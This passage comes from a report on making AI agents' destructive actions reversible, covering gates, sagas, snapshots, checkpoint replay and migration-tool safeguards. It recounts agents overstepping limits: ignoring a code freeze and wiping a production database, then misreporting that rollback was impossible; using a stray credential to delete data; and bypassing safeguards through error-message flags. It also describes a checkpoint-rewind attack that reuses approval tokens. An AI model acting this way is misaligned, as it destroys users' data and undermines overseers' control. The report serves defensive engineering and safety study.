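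| Update a row | Write back the old value only if the row is unchanged since the agent's update | Exact | Keeps a later change to that row |

In the Git test, the undo removed a colleague's commit instead of the agent's, because the command moves the branch back by one commit and the colleague had committed after the agent. The colleague's file remained on disk. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The registry had labelled the commit tool R1 without mentioning either condition.

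These tests were small, with two or four text samples per case and no concurrent writers, but the undos that first checked for later changes never erased any. This suggests that an undo needs a check immediately before it runs, as well as a label on the original action.

The right class for an action such as closing a tab can also depend on software that the gate doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into plain web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the unsaved text but Safari didn't, and all three lost text typed into a richer editor.

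### Searching for an undo before acting

Instead of looking up a class, *POLAR* searches for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse a proposed action. An expert first writes down how the effects of each tool can be undone, and the system keeps a record of the current bookings, orders and accounts. Each step in the reversal gets a score:

| How the step reverses the effect | Score |
|---|---|
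| Another tool undoes it exactly | *w* |
| It can be undone while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing does, because the action used up something irreplaceable or affected an outside party | 0 |

Here *w* is the expert's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1. The score of the whole sequence is the lowest score among its steps, and the version tested refuses any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent is about to change a passenger's flight, and the passenger could later change back by paying a fare difference. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the change goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76, so the change is refused.

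The researchers tested six models as customer service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telecoms company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and company. On the airline tasks, the average reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. Overall, it rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. The largest fall was in the shop tasks, from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which are hard to reverse but may be what the customer asked for.

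The reward measures whether the agent completed its task correctly, so the results don't show how much harm the gate prevented. The improvement on the airline tasks may not have come from the search. In one comparison, the researchers allowed only exact reversals. The airline's tools have none, so the gate refused nearly every change, but the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Stopping a weak agent from changing bookings seems to have helped about as much as working out which changes it could reverse. POLAR also never carries out the reversal it finds, so an error in the expert's entries could lead it to approve an action that nobody can undo.

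*Revisable by Design* applies similar classes to a different problem, users changing their minds while an agent is working. The paper sorts actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It calls an action "idempotent" if it leaves the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. The word usually describes an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or many times. Deleting a row is idempotent in that usual sense, so the MCP hint of the same name can apply to a destructive tool.

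If new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done, the penalty for adapting depends on the action's class. Undoing an idempotent action carries no penalty, undoing a reversible one carries a small penalty, and a compensable one carries a penalty that can't be avoided. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. The paper proves this from the definitions and concludes that a better model can't reduce these penalties once the agent has acted. But a better model could postpone the non-refundable booking until the user has settled on a date, and the paper recommends deferring irreversible steps.

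The paper's method goes back to just before the first conflicting action, keeps the earlier work and makes a new plan. In simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting from scratch, and discarded an average of 0.78 steps instead of 11.41. The researchers wrote and labelled the tools themselves, so the test measures what an agent can do with correct labels, which real tools often lack.

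### Migration tools that changed because of agents

The makers of a tool can also change what it allows. Madden describes a developer who asked an agent to change one field in a schema, and the agent ended up dropping 87 tables. The project's settings file contained the production database's address, and the migration tool had no check for this. Madden blames error messages that include instructions for getting round a safeguard, such as one that lists the flag `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed will follow those instructions.

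Older versions of Prisma also suggested resetting the database, which deletes everything in it, when the schema and the migration history didn't match. Version 6.5 removed this suggestion. When version 6.15 detects that an agent is running one of the most destructive commands, it blocks the command until a person explicitly agrees. Prisma 8, which Madden introduced in July 2026, has neither a shadow database nor a reset command.

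In Prisma 8, a developer or agent edits a file that describes the desired schema, and the tool works out the operations needed to reach it. Each database stores a marker for its current schema version. Each migration specifies its starting version, and Prisma won't run it on a database with a different marker. Prisma also runs a check before and after each operation. To add a `phone` column, for example, it checks that the column doesn't exist, adds it, and then checks that it does. If the last check fails, Prisma cancels the migration.

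Prisma labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, and other programs can read the label. A company could use this to let agents run additive migrations on their own and send destructive ones to a reviewer. On a development database, the command `db update` stops before destroying data and lists the operations that would do so. Passing `-y` approves only the operations in the current plan. If the plan drops `full_name`, for example, `-y` doesn't permit dropping the `users` table. The old `--accept-data-loss` flag covered anything the command turned out to destroy.

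These are real improvements, but some protect less than they appear to. Madden says the marker will stop a migration sent to the wrong database. That works only if the wrong database has a different version of the schema, and a company's test and production databases often have the same one. Rails, a web framework, has addressed this since 2016 by storing the name of the environment in the database and blocking attempts to drop a production database. However, its error message includes instructions for turning the check off.

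An agent can also type `-y`, or remove a table from the schema file and let Prisma drop it. Madden answers that a reviewer would see the edited file, but that requires the company to make agents wait for a review. A column that three services still read also gets the same "destructive" label as one that engineers archived and hid thirteen months ago. The label helps decide when to ask a person, but that person still has to find out what depends on the column.

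Other safeguards work from outside the migration tools. An add-on from yurukusa for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks commands known to wipe databases in Prisma, Rails, Laravel, Django and Sequelize. It would have stopped `prisma migrate reset`. But such a list can include only commands its author knows are dangerous, and the published list omits `prisma migrate diff`, the command in the Supabase incident.

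### Whether the tools or the agents are at fault

Madden blames such losses on tools more than on agents, and the Railway customer's accident supports this. His employer would benefit from the argument, since it is planning a service that would run migrations so that agents never need the production password. But the argument fits other cases too. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* explains that the company's agent picked up production credentials from a stray settings file and ran a command it had treated as read-only. A better tool, or at least a better-named command, might have prevented that loss.

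Other cases are harder to blame on the tool. *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that proposed resetting a database because of a type error. The agent later said that the database was fine and the problem needed only a small code fix. Even without the reset command, an agent with a direct connection to the database could have acted on that misdiagnosis by dropping the tables itself.

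Madden's own argument also depends on a fault in agents, which he says will bypass a protection if that looks like the way to reach their goal. He admits that an agent with the production credentials can bypass Prisma 8 too.

### Approval fatigue

A gate that asks a person also depends on that person's attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate is not alarming in itself. But Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test of whether people notice dangerous commands, the testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% throughout.

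Anthropic cited these results in August 2026 when it made automated review the default for most Claude Code users. The company benefits when its agents work longer without stopping, and the reviewer still missed 116 of the dangerous commands, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

If the figures hold elsewhere, requesting approval more often can make a gate less safe. Suppose one gate requests approval for every dangerous command, but also for so many harmless ones that the person reviewing them blocks only 5% of the dangerous ones. A second gate requests approval rarely, so the person stays alert enough to block 17% of the dangerous commands they are shown. The second gate would stop about as many dangerous commands even if it flagged only 30% of them, since 0.3 × 17% is about 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that designers should treat human attention as a limited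 budget. The gate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay made 1.57 requests per ordinary run, so a person would reach 50 requests after about 32 runs.

The evidence so far on letting people set rules in advance is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules about consequences such as spending or deleting. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, according to the summary of the results in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

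People do pay attention to some decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the agent intends to do overall. An engineer can see that a plan to rename `full_name` has no dual write, but the command that adds the new column looks fine by itself. This suggests asking for approval of the whole migration before it starts, and then again only before dropping the old column.

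The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without its effects. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, has agreed to whatever that file contains. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that requests make clear whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired.

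For the last step of the `full_name` migration, a useful request might read:

```text
Permanently delete the full_name column from PRODUCTION
Contents:     10 million names
Copy:         none
Last backup:  02:00 today, kept for 7 days
Last read:    3 days ago, by the account "reports"
```

The gate should get these facts from the database and the backup system, because an agent that has misunderstood its own command would describe the effects wrongly.

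## Undoing what an agent has done: compensation, checkpoints and copies

Some mistakes get past every gate, and someone has to undo them. Databases have a very good built-in undo, but it works only for a short time.

### Why one transaction can't cover an agent's whole task

A transaction is a group of commands that a database applies completely or not at all. Suppose an agent has to delete twelve test accounts from the `users` table:

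```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM users WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
-- the database answers: DELETE 48112
ROLLBACK;
```

The pattern also matches every address that contains a word like "contest" or "greatest". `ROLLBACK` cancels all 48,112 deletions, and no other program ever sees those customers missing. If the agent had sent `COMMIT` instead, the deletions would have been final.

Running an agent's whole task this way and committing at the end fails if the task lasts hours, for reasons that *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains. The database usually locks whatever a transaction touches until the transaction commits, so other people's work has to wait. Deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for the other, also become far more common. In an analysis the paper cites, their frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction touches, so touching ten times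 as many objects means about 10,000 times as many deadlocks. A long transaction is also more likely to be interrupted by a crash, which loses all its work.

An agent's task may also involve several companies. Some protocols can commit changes to several databases together, but each database has to hold its locks until all the others are ready. This is impractical across companies, since an airline won't keep a seat locked while an outside agent compares hotels.

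### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem's alternative is the saga, a long task divided into short transactions that each commit at once. Every step T has a compensating step C. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything succeeds
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, if the task stops after step j

A compensating step undoes the effect of one earlier step without restoring the old data. If an agent reserves a seat on a flight with 80 reservations, the count becomes 81. To compensate, the system subtracts one from the current count. Writing back 80 would erase any reservations others had made since.

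Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use the example of an agent booking a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. With some invented cancellation terms, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Booking | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Cancel, with a full refund within 24 hours |
| 2 | Berlin hotel | Cancel for free |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | Cancel for a $10 fee |
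| 4 | Cologne hotel | Cancel for free |
| 5 | Flight home | None needed, because it is the last step |

Suppose step 5 fails because the flight home now costs more than the budget allows. The agent cancels the Cologne hotel and then the train. When it tries to cancel the Berlin hotel, the hotel's booking service returns the same error on every attempt.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest two ways to handle a compensation that fails. A programmer can supply a second method for each compensation, such as emailing the hotel. Otherwise a person has to fix the problem, after which the saga continues. They admit that relying on people isn't elegant but call it practical, because the stalled saga holds no locks and delays nobody else.

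The delay may still hurt the traveller, because the 24 hours for cancelling the first flight are running out. If the software undoes the steps in strict reverse order, it has to cancel the hotel before the flight. The flight doesn't depend on the hotel, so the software should cancel the flight right away. SagaLLM records which steps depend on which others and uses that record to plan the compensations.

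If the hotel eventually agrees, the traveller has lost $10 and has no bookings. Other people may also have acted on the temporary state, for example by choosing a different hotel because this one looked full. arc42's *Saga Pattern* notes that compensation can't change what others have already observed.

A badly designed saga can make correct data look wrong. In an example from Garcia-Molina and Salem, a saga takes money out of one account in its first step and pays it into another in its third. An auditor who checks the books between those steps would find money missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend recording the amount in the database as funds in transit, so that the totals are correct after every step.

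### Putting the irreversible step in the right place

Some steps have no compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem's example is firing a missile, but a non-refundable ticket causes the same problem. The usual solution is to arrange the steps in this order:

1. Steps that the system can compensate.
2. The one step that it can't, called the pivot.
3. Steps that it can safely repeat until they succeed.

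If anything fails before the pivot, the system compensates for the earlier steps. After the pivot, according to Microsoft's guidance, those compensations no longer apply and the system must finish the task. If the flight to Berlin is non-refundable, the agent should therefore book the hotels, the train and a refundable flight home first. It should then buy the non-refundable ticket and finally add the trip to the traveller's calendar, a step it can retry as often as necessary. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction* similarly advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded.

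Expand and contract already follows this order. Engineers can undo the new columns, the dual write and the backfill. Dropping `full_name` is the pivot, and the only steps left after it are repeatable cleanup, such as deleting unused code.

The rule gives no guarantee when a task has two irreversible steps. If both flights are non-refundable and come from different airlines, the second may sell out after the agent buys the first. The agent can avoid this by buying both flights as one ticket, or by making one step reversible, for example by asking an airline to hold a seat for a day.

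### SagaLLM

SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. Chang and Geng worry mainly that a model will lose track of what it has already done, so their system keeps that record outside the model. It stores data such as booking details, along with each operation's inputs, outputs and compensation, and the dependencies between operations. Separate validation agents check each result. In one test, Chang and Geng kept each validator's input text under about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) so that the validators wouldn't lose track too.

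Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems. In one, Pat has to collect two friends from an airport before a wedding, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat leaving for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the accident but left Pat's driving time unchanged. GPT-o1 found a workable plan, but Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, because its log recorded where Pat was and how much of the journey remained.

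They describe individual schedules and don't give success rates over repeated runs. The tests also involved no real bookings, so they are better evidence about record-keeping than about compensation. The models tested are old, and current ones may well make fewer of these errors.

In a broader test, *POLAR* compares its gate with a simplified system based on SagaLLM's list of compensations. That system raised the average reward in seven of the 18 combinations of model and company, one fewer than POLAR's gate. It helped the four weaker models with airline tasks but cut gpt-oss-120B's reward in the shop from 0.455 to 0.211. A list of compensations doesn't generally make an agent better at its job, though reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

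### STRATUS

There is better evidence for undo from cloud repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that fix faults in cloud systems without human help. The team came from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM. One agent detects faults, one diagnoses them, one attempts repairs, and an undo agent reverses any repair that leaves the system worse off. To decide what counts as worse, STRATUS calculates

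severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights *w* are positive and a total outage counts as infinite. It measures the severity, runs up to 20 commands and measures again. It keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so the upgrade stays. In another, a faulty program image raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns the system to 15.

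To make this possible, STRATUS refuses any command it can't undo or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It rehearses commands where the cloud software allows. It also records each change on a stack, along with the object's earlier state, and the undo agent works back through the stack from the latest change. Only one agent may make changes at a time.

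Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo contributed on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next one. The test had only 13 problems, and a stronger model might get more repairs right the first time. But the difference is large, and it shows that undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but that result is less convincing. In eight problems it restarted the failing programs, which made the simulated faults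 disappear but might not work on real faults.

Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves a system worse than it found it, but the proof assumes that every undo is exact. They acknowledge that this is hard to achieve when programs keep their own data or interact with outside services. The proof also covers only the states before and after each repair, so it leaves out the errors customers get while severity stands at 30, which the undo doesn't reverse.

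The severity score can also miss damage. It counts alerts, broken guarantees and unhealthy machines, so it wouldn't rise if an agent deleted a backup table that no program reads. STRATUS has to rely on its ban on destructive commands to prevent such a deletion, and Chen and colleagues say their rules may not catch every destructive command.

### Snapshots, branches, rehearsals and soft deletion

Each action needs its own compensation. A copy made beforehand is more general, because whoever restores it doesn't need to know what the agent did.

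| Method | What it preserves | Main cost | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File snapshot | The files in one folder | Disk space | Databases, running programs and anything sent elsewhere |
| Database branch | A whole database at one moment | Merging the result back | Files, outside services and later changes to the original |
| Copy of a running environment | Files, memory and running programs | More to save and restore | The other end of every network connection |
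| Rehearsal on a clone | The original, while the agent practises on a copy | Building a realistic clone | Problems that appear only with live users |
| Soft deletion | Deleted rows or files | Storage, and extra care in every query | Overwritten values |

**File snapshots** are the simplest. Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, saves a Git snapshot before every tool call that changes files. According to Bernstein's *Snapshot undo and stacked branches*, a user can rewind any single step, and the command that clears out old snapshots keeps those from the last 30 days by default. A snapshot of a project folder doesn't include the database the project's code connects to. So if an agent edits a migration file and runs it, restoring the snapshot brings back the old file but leaves the new schema. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a whole file can also erase a later writer's edit.

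Snapshots can be fast. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents a file system in which an agent can open a separate branch of all its files in under 350 microseconds, however many there are. The branch uses copy-on-write, so it shares the original files and stores only what the agent changes. Keeping a small set of changes takes less than a millisecond.

**Database branches** apply the same idea to data. An agent can drop a column on a branch, run the billing service's tests against it and then delete the branch, while customers keep using the original database. *BranchBench* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that transactions, even nested ones, can't replace branches because an agent needs several lasting, isolated versions that it can use at the same time.

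Existing database products struggle when agents create many branches. *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), from Columbia University's Data, Agents, and Processes Lab, reports that in March no system could consistently finish all five test workflows within two hours. Neon and Dolt completed enough of them to compare, but TigerData and Xata didn't run reliably enough to judge. These results matter mainly for agents that explore many alternatives, because a person who opens one branch for an afternoon's work puts far less strain on a database.

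Merging a database branch is harder than creating one. If customers place 500 orders while an agent reorganises the orders table on a branch, replacing the original with the branch would lose those orders. It is usually safer to test the migration on the branch and then run it again on the live database.

**A copy of the running environment** preserves running programs as well as files. DAPLab's *StateFork Give Agents a Rewind Button* (2026) describes an agent that has started two servers, logged in to a test service and reproduced a bug in a browser. To try three different fixes, the agent needs to return to that exact point, and restoring the files alone wouldn't restart the servers or bring back the browser session. But even a perfect copy of the machine doesn't include the test service's own record of the login, so if the service has ended the session in the meantime, the restored agent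 will be logged out.

A rehearsal on a clone finds mistakes, such as a wrong address for the shadow database, before they affect the real system. The clone must have no working credentials for outside services, or a rehearsal of the billing job will send real invoices. A clone without users also won't show how long a migration would block them.

**Soft deletion** replaces a deletion with a mark:

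```sql
UPDATE users SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 4217;
```

Programs then ignore rows that have a date in `deleted_at`, and a scheduled job removes them permanently after, say, 30 days. Until then, anyone can restore the customer by clearing the date. Soft deletion works best if the agent's account has no permission to run `DELETE`. Every query must leave out the marked rows, and a monthly report that includes them will count customers who have left. A company may also have a legal duty to erase someone's data on request, which limits how long it can keep the row. Soft deletion also doesn't help when an agent overwrites a name with the wrong one.

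### The agent that pays twice

Restoring an agent can cause an irreversible mistake. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state, so that the agent can resume after a crash. But a checkpoint can't include what has happened in outside systems, such as a bank's.

In an example from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the payment. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

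Banks guard against repeated requests by ignoring a second payment with the same reference number. An ordinary program sends the same number when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and makes up a different number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer doesn't solve this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

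Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint, and in none of the ten without one. They tested only one model, but they also found user reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated emails and charges. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding an agent doesn't undo its effects on outside systems.

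Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse a permission. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a single-use token for it. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment before it used the token and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. This attack worked in both attempts when the deletion service checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used tokens.

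ACRFence is a proposal to prevent both problems. Software outside the agent would log every irreversible call, and the log would survive a restore. When the restored agent made a similar call, a second model would compare it with the log. If only details such as the reference number had changed, the software would return the recorded reply instead of making a second payment. If the recipient or the amount had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built it, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived.

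A simpler precaution for payments, which needs no second model, is for the payment tool to derive the reference number from something fixed, such as the invoice number, instead of letting the agent invent one. The bank would then recognise a repeated payment. Many actions have no such number, though, and many services don't check for repeats.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) follows up this work with a formal specification, checked by computer, of what should happen when an agent resumes. It also measures how well five frameworks follow the specification and supplies a repair that works where a framework saves and loads its checkpoints.

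### Messages that people have read

A copy or log can't undo a message once someone has read it. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sending a second letter to explain the problem, which is still the best remedy known.

Many agent tasks mix effects like this with reversible ones. A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co describes a user who clicks "undo" after an agent has sent two emails, created a calendar invitation, updated a customer's record, charged a card and posted in a chat channel. The software can restore the record if it saved the old value when the agent changed it. Working out that value later may be impossible, because a list of the agent's actions may show only what it wrote. A down migration has the same weakness. The charge needs a refund, and cancelling the invitation sends another message to every guest.

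The post recommends telling the user exactly what remains, which might look like this:

```text
Reversed:      customer record restored to its earlier values
In progress:   $40 refund, about 3 working days
Not reversed:  2 emails, delivered to 4 people
               (draft correction attached for you to check)
```

It also recommends limiting how many calls an undo may make. An agent that plans its own compensations may apologise for the cancelled meeting, then apologise to people who were confused by the first apology, and end up doing more than the original task did.

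### Guarantees in the environment

Few research systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and called rollback "the rarest capability" in the life of such information. Most of the research covers how agents store and retrieve information, and much less covers how to correct it. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count, so it shows where research is concentrated but not exactly how rare rollback is.

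DAPLab argues that safety guarantees should come from the databases, file systems and other software around an agent. Most safety work instead tries to improve the agent through better reasoning, prompts or guardrails, which makes a disaster less likely but doesn't rule one out. The benefits of automation build up gradually, while the loss of a single database can outweigh them all, so companies that can't rule out a disaster won't adopt agents, however well the agents usually perform. Under DAPLab's proposal, agents would work on isolated branches, and the environment would enforce rules about how data may flow before an action takes effect.

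This argument is strongest for data that a company controls. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the agent could delete both. If the storage system had refused all requests to delete backups less than 30 days old, those backups would have survived whatever the agent decided. The same rule would also protect them from later models and from engineers' mistakes.

A company can't roll back changes in someone else's bank or inbox. A database also can't detect a wrong price that is a valid number, so an agent can make a bad change that breaks no rule, and someone has to notice it before the old copies expire. DAPLab's own tests suggest that today's branching databases aren't ready for this use. Until they are, much still depends on what the agent chooses to do, and that will remain true for actions that reach outside the company.

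### Whether easy undo makes people and agents careless

People may take more risks when they feel protected, so a reliable undo could lead users to check less and agents to try more. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI agents. The nearest evidence is from STRATUS, which retried at least once in more than 80% of problems and at least five times in more than 30%. But Chen and colleagues designed it to retry, so this doesn't show that undo made the model careless. DAPLab considers bolder exploration one of the main benefits of undo.

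Carelessness seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit of undo for the mistakes it covers. If undo repairs 90% of the damage from those mistakes, they would have to become ten times as common before they did more damage than they would without undo. But undo repairs none of the damage from sending a confidential file to the wrong person, so if users make such mistakes twice as often, the harm doubles. People who are used to undoing file edits may approve emails just as quickly.

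A fairly simple experiment could test the effect on agents. Researchers could give an agent the same tasks on a test database, tell it in half the runs that a snapshot exists, and compare how often it chooses a destructive command over a staged one with and without that information.

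## How current models treat destructive commands, and training that changes it

Backups and gates limit the damage an agent can do, but an agent that rarely chooses a destructive command will need them less often. AI companies now train models to avoid such commands, and they publish test results. The best-known losses had different causes, so a model that passes one kind of test may still cause a loss in another way.

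### Three losses with different causes

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which hosts apps and provides agents to write them. By his account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran a command that emptied the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, so nothing blocked the command. The agent still had access to the live data, and Replit did not yet separate development databases from production ones. Vanlightly recalls this case, in which the agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

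In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database while working on a routine task in a test environment. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential didn't work, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, the hosting company. That credential was created for managing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest separate copy was three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

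In July 2026 users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called it an honest mistake by the model. In a command line, the variable `HOME` holds the location of the user's own folder. The model tried to point `HOME` at a temporary folder, and then deleted the real one by mistake. These two commands show one way that can happen:

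```sh
HOME=/tmp/test-home ./run_tests.sh
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only for the test program. In the second line, `HOME` again means the user's real home folder, so the command deletes their documents, settings and projects. Codex normally prevents this by restricting changes to the project's folder, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains. The users who lost files had given the agent full access, which removes the restriction. Files deleted with `rm` don't go to a recycle bin, so recovering them generally requires a backup.

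The Replit agent ignored an instruction, the PocketOS agent worked around an obstacle, and GPT-5.6 Sol mistook a real folder for a temporary one. The agent in the Supabase incident made the same kind of mistake as Sol when it gave the production database's address as the shadow database's. Training a model to obey a freeze wouldn't necessarily teach it to check what a variable refers to.

### What incidents can't show about rates

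These cases show what an agent can do when its permissions extend beyond its task, but not how often agents do it. A founder who loses a database is much more likely to write about it than a user who loses one spare file, and nobody reports when an agent decides not to drop a table.

The number of reports also depends on how many people use a model. Suppose ten users of one model report losses in a million sessions, and five users of another report losses in 100,000. The second model has half as many reports but five times the rate. Comparing rates requires knowing the number of sessions. In a controlled test, researchers know how many times each model faced the same situation.

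### Rewarding a model for leaving a user's edits alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. Suppose an agent is changing a file called `users.sql`, and the user adds a `phone` column to the same file. The agent's tests fail, so it runs `git checkout -- users.sql`, which returns the file to the last version staged or committed in Git. The user hadn't staged or committed the new column, so Git has no copy of it. Training that rewards an agent only for passing tests doesn't discourage it from discarding the user's work this way.

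OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes training agents to avoid destructive commands. During reinforcement learning, a second model plays the user and makes edits that conflict with the agent's work. The agent earns a reward if it finishes without reverting those edits. This directly addresses the problem of later writers, because the agent has to work around changes it didn't make.

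OpenAI also created a test that measures how well a model preserves such edits and avoids destructive actions, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

Training may not explain all of the improvement in scores. OpenAI's published results don't compare the same model with and without the simulated user. The largest rise, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training as before, plus new instructions in the Codex software for the model to settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

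OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that earlier models were given extra prompts to be cautious during the tests. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 to work more independently, so it trained the model to protect users' edits without such prompts. Sol's 0.83 may therefore reflect better training than some earlier models' higher scores, although users care about the result, not how OpenAI achieved it.

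Mowshowitz notes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a score of 0.88 means the model failed to avoid a destructive action in 12% of cases. If an agent met ten such conflicts during a project, each with an independent 12% risk, its chance of getting through all ten without damage would be 0.88^10, or about 28%. Real projects should be safer, since OpenAI designs the test conflicts to be difficult.

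Leaving a user's edits alone is also easier for an agent than undoing its own work without disturbing them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a second test, in which an agent has to reverse its own changes after a long session and keep the user's.

| Model | Reversed its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
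| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the worst results on this test, despite having the best avoidance score of the three models. Training it not to revert a user's edits evidently didn't enable it to distinguish those edits from its own. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained specifically for this task, did much better, but its perfect-reversal score was still only 0.18. Using snapshots, with a check for later changes, would be a safer way to undo a long session than asking the agent to reverse its actions from memory.

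### The setback with GPT-5.6 Sol

The avoidance test covers one kind of damage. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI looked for other kinds by simulating the model's use inside the company. The researchers took the beginnings of real coding sessions and had different models continue them. Another model imitated the tools' replies, and a monitor rated each continuation's severity from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system, and uploading private files to an unapproved service, so a rate of severity-3 actions covers more than deletions. Severity 4 means actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

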